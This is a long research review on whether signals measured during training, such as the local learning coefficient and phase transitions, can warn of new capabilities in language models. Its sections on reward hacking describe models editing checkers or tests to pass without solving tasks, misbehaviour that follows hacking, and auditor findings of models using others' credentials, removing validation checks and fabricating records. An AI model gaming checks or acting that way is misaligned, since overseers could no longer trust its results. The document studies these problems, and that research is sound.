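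*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. In training, OpenAI had used a grader meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their answers to fine-tune new models. The reward rose for a reason that nobody intended, as it does when a reward model favours long answers, which is the bias that patterning reduced in the nine-billion-parameter model.

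### The onset of hacking

Coding tasks make hacking easy to study because a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by interfering with the tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using versions of the open model Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

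In their setup, an attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that a hack can satisfy. A genuine solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. The table shows how this affects the average for three hypothetical models whose failed attempts all compile:

| Attempts solved genuinely | Attempts hacked | Attempts failed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
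| 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.9 |

If the first model turns into the third, the reward rises steeply, with the same curve as if it had turned into the second. The curve therefore shows that a milestone has occurred but not what kind. If the second model turns into the third, the reward doesn't change, although the model has lost more than half of its genuine successes, so the curve doesn't show this milestone at all.

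*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured both rewards directly. The models had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and could also edit the code that checked the answer. The researchers trained the models only on the checker's result, but also recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

Two of the eight initial models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to contain hacks. Several more then learned to hack. These models began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero but were exploiting the checker within about 100 steps. One seven-billion-parameter model ended up hacking 96 per cent of the time. In the worst cases, the proxy reward rose while the true reward collapsed. Other models, including the eight-billion-parameter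 Llama 3.1, never hacked much.

Fine-tuning primed the model to hack, but the change became visible only later. A behavioural test at the end of fine-tuning would have shown almost no hacking, and so would the reward at the start of reinforcement learning. An internal measure that distinguished a model primed to hack from one that wasn't would have given warning, but Khalifa and colleagues did not look for one.

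Even the rate of hacking before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably predict how hacking develops during training. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, argues that hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward. Deng and colleagues credit this work with showing that the initial rate gives some information about onset. In their own runs, though, some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway mark.

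A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of hacking by a constant factor. A model that starts out hacking 0.1 per cent of the time, with odds that grow 10 per cent per update, reaches a rate of 50 per cent after about 72 updates. A model that starts at 1 per cent, with odds that grow 5 per cent per update, takes about 94. The first model's rate stays below 5 per cent for about 42 of its 72 updates, so the later rise looks sudden on a graph.

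The growth rate depends on the training recipe. Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, probably because it was more likely to stumble on a hack early and be rewarded for it. Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. Chance played a large part. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, and were off by 24 per cent on average.

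Their simulator did better. It tracks the probabilities of solving, hacking or failing each problem, and learns from a few real runs how rewarding one outcome changes the others. After learning from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset in eight unseen recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11 per cent. The researchers then used it to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 97 per cent compared with four standard orderings.

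Unlike most results on milestones, this one predicts when a specific change will occur in a model that nobody has trained yet, and it does so without measuring the network's internals. But the simulator relies on a detector that already recognises the hack, so it could not predict a kind of hack that nobody had labelled. It also works only for problems from the pool it was trained on.

### Whether other misbehaviour arrives with hacking

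The onset of hacking would matter more as a milestone if other bad behaviour came with it. Anthropic reported such a link in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to the training data, then trained them on coding tasks Anthropic had used for its own models. Models that learned to hack also reportedly behaved worse in unrelated tests.

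In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at AISI with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack reliably when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told the models not to use them. When the information about the hacks came only from invented documents, two of the four models learned to hack.

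The wider effects were inconsistent. On a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, two runs of the smallest model misbehaved 65 and 39 per cent of the time. The largest model showed little increase in misbehaviour when the prompt described the hacks, and that model's overall misbehaviour fell when the prompt was combined with the documents. Two of the models had already become worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. In these runs, then, hacking is at best a partial guide to how a model will behave elsewhere.

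The reproduction also does not show whether the wider misbehaviour appears suddenly. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. In the others, they tested a checkpoint just after hacking had peaked, which can show that misbehaviour had increased by then but not whether it rose before, alongside or after hacking.

Reward did not reliably track even the hacking. In several long runs, reward collapsed to nearly zero, and then the model learned to hack again, more robustly than before. A monitor that treated each sharp change as a milestone would have raised three alarms. The researchers don't know why the collapse happens and suspect it may be a fault of the training process.

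### When reward alone is enough

Reward alone is enough when the grader measures what the developer wants, the tasks stay the same, and the new ability raises the score on enough tasks to stand out. The gridworld met all three conditions, and there the LLC added nothing to what researchers could learn from reward about the timing of the two main transitions. Much ordinary progress in coding or mathematics probably comes close to meeting them too, provided developers log each kind of task separately.

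Hacking breaks the first condition. Developers can partly fix this by comparing the training reward with the score on hidden tests that are not used in training. If the reward rises while the hidden score stays flat or falls, something is wrong. This comparison would have revealed the hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' models, but it works only where someone can check the answer independently, which is much harder for an essay or a long research task than for arithmetic.

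The LLC could in principle help where the comparison is impossible. Under the regret version of the theory, when two policies earn the same reward, learning favours the one with the lower LLC. A single trick that works on every task might well constrain fewer parameters than genuine solutions to thousands of different problems. If so, a switch to hacking could show up as a fall in the LLC while the reward stays flat.

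None of these studies of hacking estimated an LLC, so this is still a guess. The gridworld also gives reason for caution, because in every run its LLC fell while the reward stayed flat and the mouse kept fetching the cheese exactly as before.

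## Whether transitions in small tasks predict transitions in general capability

Developers worry most about broad abilities, such as planning, writing software or deceiving a tester. Most of the transitions researchers have found are in narrow skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence or steering a mouse to its cheese. Milestone monitoring can work on a frontier model only if large models change in steps and a step in a small task predicts a step in a broad ability. There is plenty of evidence on the first condition, though it is mixed, and almost none on the second.

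### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which language models scored at chance until they reached a certain size and then did far better. They called the abilities that appeared this way emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as typical cases. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks.

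Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, and the scorer gives credit only when all ten are right:

| Accuracy on each token | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are entirely right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted such results with continuous measures, the curves mostly became smooth.

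The choice of horizontal axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size, which compresses a gain spread over a tenfold increase in size into one division of the axis. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, instead used ordinary training steps. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked its vocabulary. Several measures changed together when the model stopped producing fragments and started producing real words, though the loss curves showed nothing unusual. A sudden change therefore requires neither a large model nor a logarithmic axis, but learning to spell is much narrower than general ability.

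In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that on certain tasks an ability appears once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring is continuous. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions a more mundane explanation, that larger models get predictably better at using examples in the prompt and gain more from instruction tuning.

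Most of this evidence compares finished models of different sizes, while a monitor compares checkpoints of one model, so the evidence doesn't transfer directly. Both positions still matter for monitoring. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, an ability can appear suddenly to a model's users without any sudden change inside the model. A monitor looking for internal steps would find none, but a developer who logged the probability of each correct token would have advance warning. If Du and colleagues are right, a small model whose loss never reaches the threshold will never show the ability, so developers can't use it to study the ability before training the large one.

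### What averaging hides

Learning can be abrupt even when the loss curve is smooth. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on the tokens it helps predict, and those are one token in 100,000. Learning the skill then lowers the average loss by 0.00001 nats. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, a test on 10 million tokens measures the average with a standard error of about 0.0006 nats, about 60 times the drop. Using the same test text at every checkpoint removes much of this noise, but the change in loss between checkpoints still includes the effect of everything else the model learned.

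If the model learns 10,000 such skills at times scattered over 1,000 checkpoints, it learns about ten between one checkpoint and the next. The loss drops by roughly 0.0001 nats each time, so the curve looks smooth, as the sceptics' averaging argument implies.

The jump is obvious on tokens that need the skill. Across 1,000 of them, the average loss falls by 1 nat, with a standard error of only 0.06. But 1,000 such tokens are scattered through 100 million tokens of ordinary text, so this test requires knowing which tokens to pick out.

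Rarity also dilutes an LLC estimate. A skill that pins 60 parameters adds 30 to the true LLC however rarely the model uses it, but the rarer the skill, the less it adds to the estimate. Suppose that if every token needed the skill, the data would pull 100 times as hard as the sampler's spring in each of the 60 directions. Under the soft-count formula, the skill would then add 29.7 to the estimate. If only one token in 100,000 needs the skill, the pull is 100,000 times weaker and the skill adds 0.03. A whole-model LLC curve on ordinary text would miss the skill for much the same reason that the loss curve does.

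Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made this picture into a theory of why loss falls so regularly as models grow. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the $k$-th most used skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that remains after the model has learned $n$ skills is proportional to

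$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law, as researchers observe, even though the model learns each skill all at once. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a model has to learn four times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to sort a language model's behaviour into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law that the theory requires.

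Singular learning theory predicts a similar order. Suppose two skills each add 30 to the LLC and reduce the loss by 1 nat per use, but one is used on one token in 100,000 and the other on one in a million. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner acquires the first after about 53 million tokens and the second after about 610 million. The theory is therefore compatible with the sceptics' expectation of a huge number of tiny transitions.

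Researchers can recover some hidden steps by splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples with similarly shaped loss curves, on the theory that examples that improve together depend on the same skill. They also split each example's loss change by direction in parameter space. At every checkpoint they found the directions in which the loss curved most steeply, kept only those along which the loss fell over the run as a whole, and calculated how much of each example's improvement came from movement along each one.

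They tested this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the plain loss curves separated the digit positions. Grouping the curves for single directions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which was not visible in the plain curves because each example depends on several skills. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model.

The method is hard to use as an alarm during training, because the directions come from checkpoints across the whole run and the filter needs the final checkpoint. It also dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the date alone doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

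*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a more direct example of a smooth curve hiding sudden improvements. The researchers trained a version of BERT, an early language model, while suppressing an attention pattern linked to syntax. The model's loss on ordinary validation text declined smoothly, but its ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in separate jumps, starting with the longest.

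### Steps in released checkpoints

A few developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, so outsiders can look for transitions in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Pythia is the most studied family, and others include OLMo and Apertus.

Some of the clearest transitions come very early in training. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured how the internal representation of a document changes from layer to layer. The later layers of all eight finished models they tested kept documents within one small region of a two-dimensional map. In that region, documents are easy to tell apart and the tokens within each one still vary in many directions. Randomly initialised networks mostly drifted out of it. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of later-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost zero to the great majority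 between training steps 256 and 512.

The two steps are neighbouring checkpoints in a set of 19 that Song and colleagues spaced logarithmically over training, so the change could have taken up to 256 steps. By step 512 the model had completed less than 0.4 per cent of its training. During the jump the network goes from hardly working to working, long before it gains any ability that would interest a safety evaluator.

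*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. It uses a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for many checkpoints at once, to measure how strongly each feature is present at each of 32 checkpoints in a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B.

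Both models went through two phases. At first the loss fell quickly while the models matched the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and hardly any new features formed. Around step 1,000, most of the lasting features began to appear. Ge and colleagues also found that, in the smaller model, the features' directions around this step turned nearly at right angles to their old ones. More complex features tended to come later, though the correlation was modest (0.31, from 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity).

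Two models more than forty times apart in size reached the turning point at about the same stage of training, which is encouraging for using small models to learn about large ones. But the developers trained all the Pythia models in the same way, so the shared training schedule could explain the matching timing. After the turning point, some features appeared abruptly and others built up slowly, and they reached full strength at many different times.

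In one training run described in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), features that a model can pick up from single words, such as the sentiment of an adjective, appeared suddenly, while features that depend on combining several words, including syntax, emerged gradually. This suggests that whether a transition is sudden might depend on how much combining the ability requires, though the evidence comes from a single model. If the pattern holds more widely, it is bad for monitoring, because broad abilities depend heavily on combining information and would emerge gradually.

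Later in training, apparent steps are harder to interpret. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) compares the text that Pythia checkpoints generate before and after each point in training. The score is 0 if the two sets of outputs are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart. Like the LLC, the method doesn't require choosing a skill to test. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

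When Arnold and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, on seven very short prompts, the average score peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. All three peaks were outliers, in which the output changed severely at one checkpoint and then almost fully reverted. An alarm based on this comparison would have gone off three times without any lasting change. When they compared six checkpoints on each side, a peak near step 80,000 remained, at about the time that the weights in one layer were changing quickly. Other prompts gave peaks at other times, as one would expect if a model learns different things at different times.

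In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model), which each have about a billion active parameters. Some attention heads become attention sinks, which attend to the first token of a text whatever it is. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in Pythia 1B and OLMoE it rose gradually. The same structure can therefore form abruptly in one model and gradually in another even when both train on the same collection of text, as OLMo 1B and OLMoE did.

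The change may also have been more gradual than "leapt" implies, because the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, nearly 5 per cent of the run, and the study used only ten checkpoints per model.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, across 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The heads appeared abruptly, but the researchers decline to call this a phase transition. They warn that the abruptness may depend on the optimiser, data mixture and learning-rate schedule of the single run they studied.

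The most interesting evidence from larger models comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). One test swapped the labels in familiar classification tasks, so that the examples in the prompt might label positive film reviews as negative. A model that learns from the examples gives the swapped labels, while one that relies on memorised patterns gives the usual ones. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between the two behaviours.

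Scores on common datasets stayed stable throughout. The hops could also affect more than a single odd task, since an OLMo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalised consistently better across the test suite than one at 4.9 trillion. Large models therefore change in ways that ordinary scores do not reflect, and some of those changes concern a fairly general trait, how much a model relies on its input. But this trait comes and goes, so it does not suit a milestone, which is supposed to mark something that has formed.

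### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

Grokking would be a natural link between small tasks and general ability, but pretraining differs from the classic grokking experiments. In those experiments, a small network fits all its training examples and only much later begins to get unseen examples right. In pretraining, a language model sees most of its text about once, and nobody sets aside a matching test for each skill.

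In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge after light fine-tuning. Benchmark scores started to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and code. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalise, because different groups of data went through the change at different times. This is another case of the averaging problem.

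Li and colleagues also proposed an internal signal based on the routes that memorised texts take through OLMoE's parallel blocks, or experts. The routes for different texts became more alike, and smoother from layer to layer, while the loss on those texts stayed flat. These measures correlated strongly with benchmark scores. Measuring the routes takes almost no extra compute, so the idea deserves a proper trial, but with ten checkpoints any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

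Part of the evidence for sudden generalisation comes from how the researchers sorted the data. They grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently correctly. The model must have answered every question in a group wrongly at the checkpoint just before, or the question would belong to an earlier group. Each group's accuracy therefore has to jump from 0 to 100 per cent, however gradually the model learned. The delay after memorisation doesn't follow from the grouping in the same way.

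Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern, and that Li and colleagues defined grokking without a held-out set. Their design is closer to the classic grokking setup. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they identified the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical. They labeled the pair "exposed" if that exact phrase had occurred in the training text and "unexposed" otherwise.

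The models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs before the unexposed ones. To check that this delay wasn't due to chance in how the pairs were split, Muckatira and colleagues compared it with the delays in 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. Five of the six grammatical phenomena that met their criteria passed this test in at least two of the three training runs of the 60-million-parameter model, and they dropped the sixth. Most of the improvement in predicting the unexposed phrases happened during the delay, and attention from the deciding word to the relevant earlier word grew in a few heads.

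This is good evidence that a model can know the familiar cases of a rule before it can apply the rule to new ones. It is weaker evidence of step-like transitions, because the researchers chose phenomena neither too easy nor too hard to show a delay within 2,000 training steps. It also concerns one grammatical rule at a time. Muckatira and colleagues hope developers could use such signals to decide when to change the data mixture for a particular skill, which is a more modest use than warning of dangerous abilities.

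### Structures that recur in larger models

Small models can be a guide to large ones only if both develop some of the same mechanisms. The evidence that they do is encouraging, especially for induction heads.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues connected the formation of induction heads to a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in in-context learning. This remains the best candidate for a small structure that predicts a general ability, since learning from the prompt is a much broader skill than continuing a repeated sequence. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call the timing an interesting coincidence. By holding chosen parts of a network's internal activity fixed while training it on synthetic data, they identified three smaller circuits that have to come together before the heads form. They also found that the timing of the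 transition depends on properties of the data, so timing observed on one training set doesn't predict timing on another.

The circuit stays small as models grow. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion to Xu's study, found between 3 and 11 induction heads in models from 124 million to about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B has 3 among its 128 heads, and OLMo 1B has 3 among its 256. A monitor could track so few heads if they could be identified.

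The heads in the final induction circuit are difficult to pick out early. Xu found that about two thirds of them had already qualified when the circuit first formed, but that the early and final circuits overlapped by only about a third. For example, if five heads qualify early and two of them are among the final three, the early screen has found two thirds of the final circuit, but the two groups share only two of six heads. Strong early heads faded, and others joined the circuit late in training.

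Xu also reports a possible early warning sign. Xu ran heads on random sequences with one repeated pair of tokens and measured how many independent directions each head's outputs filled, since a head that copies varied tokens has to produce varied outputs. In every final induction head sampled, this number was already raised at or before the checkpoint where the head began to behave like an induction head. But Xu started from heads known to have ended up in the circuit, and using the signal in a live run would also require knowing how many heads show it and never become induction heads. Choosing these test sequences also requires knowing in advance that induction is the skill to look for.

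The timing of transitions doesn't carry over between models of different sizes. In the three-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the induction circuit formed between about 13 and 34 per cent of the way through training, or roughly 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens. In Xu's models, it had formed by 2.1 per cent of the way through training, which was somewhere between 6 and 23 billion tokens.

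The transition may also be more gradual in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues identified 827 features that respond to induction patterns. Most of them appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, after the features that respond to the previous token. This order matches the small model's, but what looked like a distinct stage there is spread over most of the run here. The comparison is only suggestive, because one result counts heads and the other counts features.

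*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how Pythia models complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is Anna. Individual attention heads joined and left the circuit during training, but the procedure they carried out stayed largely the same. Larger models used most of the same procedure as Pythia-160M, along with a kind of head that Pythia-160M did not use. The smallest Pythia model never learned the task, and the researchers lacked the compute to include the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models.

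Susceptibilities allow a broader comparison because they don't require choosing a task. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how each attention head in the three-million-parameter model responds when a given token in a given context gets slightly more weight in the data. The pattern of responses separated the induction heads from the heads that memorise common token combinations.

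In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this to Pythia-14M with 780,000 tokens in context. They gave every token a list of responses, one per head, and looked for groups of tokens with similar lists. They found 510 groups, including opening brackets in function calls, variable names in mathematics and the months of the year. The same symbol often fell into different groups depending on its use, as with asterisks for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics. About half the groups matched features that another interpretability method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in Pythia-70M.

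Gordon and colleagues then tested whether tokens that belong together in the 14-million-parameter model also belong together in larger ones. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and calculated what share of a group's links lead outside the group. This share is about 1 for randomly chosen tokens, but it was well below 1 for the 510 groups in every model they tried, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

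This is evidence that small and larger models respond to the same patterns in text. But it comes from finished models, so it doesn't show whether the groups form in steps or in the same order. When the researchers searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups, although larger models presumably respond to more patterns. They suggest that sampling gets harder in higher dimensions and that the structure becomes more diffuse. They also note that nobody has demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

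### From a component to a broad ability

A structure that recurs in larger models can be necessary for a broad ability without being a sign that the ability is about to appear. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked three behaviours across checkpoints of OLMo-2 models, using prompts that contained labelled examples. From the first checkpoint tested, both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models could copy a label that appeared more than once. They next learned to hold back when no label was repeated, and finally to retrieve the label that matched the new item's class.

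The smaller model learned to hold back somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens, and the larger one had done so by 42 billion. Only the larger model learned the third behaviour, by 630 billion tokens, when it was right on about two thirds of the prompts. The smaller model still couldn't do it after 4 trillion tokens. The order was the same as far as the smaller model got, but its copying and holding back did not indicate whether the third behaviour would follow. Each test used only thirty prompts, so the figures are rough.

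A jump in one skill could cause a jump on a broader task if that skill is the last one missing. Suppose a task needs five skills, the model has four of them at 95 per cent reliability, and the fifth rises from 20 to 95 per cent. Success on the whole task then rises from 16 to 77 per cent, and someone monitoring training who knew which skill was missing could forecast the jump. If the same skill had improved while two others were still at 20 per cent, success would have risen only from about 0.7 to 3.4 per cent.

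A transition in a small task is therefore informative when someone knows what else the broad ability needs. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also notes that a transition on a task doesn't show whether a model has learned one reusable computation or several partial ones. This matters because a reusable computation might transfer to many other tasks, while several partial ones probably wouldn't.

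A general ability is made up of many composite abilities, each missing a different part. Even if each one jumps when the model learns its missing part, the jumps would come at different times and average out, as the jumps in loss do. The exception would be a part that many abilities lack at the same moment. In-context learning may have been such a part, but it emerges so early in training that a developer could learn little from it about the dangerous abilities of a nearly finished model.

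*Logic Before Language* (2026) cites studies in which language models acquire skills in broadly the same order across random seeds, model families and mixtures of training data. If that holds for harder skills, developers could forecast a skill they fear by testing for the skills that usually come just before it, without measuring the model's internals.

### The missing test

Researchers have not yet chosen a small-task transition in advance and used it to predict a later jump in a broad ability of a larger model. In nearly all the work so far, they found a transition first and then looked for something that had changed at the same time.

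*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) comes closest in design. The task is to compare two things, such as which of two countries is larger. In controlled training runs, the researchers found three phases of learning. In one, the model guessed from how often each name occurs in text. They traced this phase to the fact that a few names are very common and most are rare. They then applied the same analysis to 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text.

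A pattern from a controlled setting led the researchers to ask whether a much larger model goes through the same phases. But the small and large models face the same narrow task, so the comparison doesn't test whether those phases predict any broad ability. The smaller OLMo-2 models didn't reliably learn to compare countries by area, so the researchers could run their wider set of nine comparison tasks only on the 32-billion-parameter model.

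A full test would start with a written prediction. It might state that when the LLC of a named group of heads flattens out on a named set of texts, the model's average score on fifty unrelated reasoning tasks will rise within five checkpoints by at least three times its usual gain. The researchers would choose the heads, the texts and the threshold using small models only. They would score the reasoning tasks with a continuous measure as well as by exact answers, to make sure that any jump wasn't produced by the scoring method.

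The researchers would also need to know how often such a prediction comes true by chance. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and the broad score jumps at four of them. A randomly placed window of five checkpoints would contain a jump about 18 per cent of the time. One successful prediction would therefore mean little, but correct predictions in three independent runs would happen by chance only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The runs should have different schedules and data, as the OLMo, Pythia and Apertus families do, because a change in the learning rate could cause both the step in the small task and the jump in the broad score. The researchers would have to count false alarms too.

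The LLC should also forecast the jump in general capability better than measures that take less compute. The loss curve, the number of tokens trained on so far and the model's accuracy on the small task might each do as well. If accuracy on the small task did, the transition would still be informative, but finding it would not require a sampler.

Compute isn't the main obstacle. A whole-model curve through 26 checkpoints of all four OLMo-2 models would take about 700 chip-hours, assuming the short chains that Urdshals and colleagues ran on Pythia and compute that grows in proportion to model size. An academic laboratory could run a modest version.

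Finding a broad jump to predict may be the harder problem. OLMo 3 and Apertus scored steadily on common datasets throughout pretraining, so those scores showed no jump to predict. A better target would be the switches between memorised patterns and in-context learning, since they affect many tasks and ordinary benchmarks miss them. A small pilot could test whether LLC or susceptibility measurements, without behavioural tests, can distinguish the pair of OLMo 3 checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, which generalise differently, from several pairs that generalise alike.

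## What the method would add to testing checkpoints directly

A developer can find out what a partly trained model can do by loading a checkpoint and running capability tests on it. If the model passes a test, the developer doesn't have to work out whether a new skill or a change in learning rate caused a bend in a training curve. Milestone monitoring is worth adding only if it reveals something that a sensible schedule of tests would miss or find too late.

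### When developers test now

In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power), even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic will analyse a single model's risks if it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or within 30 days of concluding that a model its own staff use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These requirements apply only once a model is in use, so they don't cover models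 still in training. Some checks do come earlier. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment and monitoring during training.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It watches reinforcement learning more closely. Staff track how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next, which helps them decide whether to continue, change or pause a run (*How we measure alignment*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

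OpenAI's capability thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company decided in August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In November the company was still grading new models by the "High" and "Critical" thresholds.

The rules may soon apply earlier in a model's development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the plan would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally.

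Direct testing has already led OpenAI to pause work on an unreleased model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal evaluations together with expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. Proponents of milestones want this outcome, and OpenAI reached it without measuring any loss landscape. The announcement leaves open how long Astra might have had such capabilities before anyone ran the tests.

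### What an internal signal might catch

People tend to write tests for problems they already know about. OpenAI writes that it often creates a fixed set of test tasks after identifying a way a model fails, so a new kind of failure starts out with no test. An LLC estimate doesn't require anyone to have named the ability first, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues once used one to find previously unknown changes in what some attention heads do.

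Developers also misjudge what their models can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A safeguard that staff turn on only when they expect danger won't protect against dangers they fail to anticipate. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Milestone monitoring is meant to detect such changes.

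Still, there are other ways to search for the unexpected. OpenAI gives auditor agents (AI systems that test other AI systems) considerable compute to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress and fabricating replacement records. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI writes new tests. An auditor produces examples of misbehaviour that people can read, which an LLC curve can't provide. But it observes only behaviour, so it can't find a structure that has formed in the model without yet affecting what the model does.

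*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) argues for monitoring models during training, comparing analysis of a finished model to an autopsy, which comes too late to prevent anything. That objection applies less to checkpoint tests, which also happen during training. The method improves on those tests only if the internal change comes before the behavior, as it seems to have done when fine-tuning primed Khalifa and colleagues' models to hack before they started hacking.

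### Tests that models recognise

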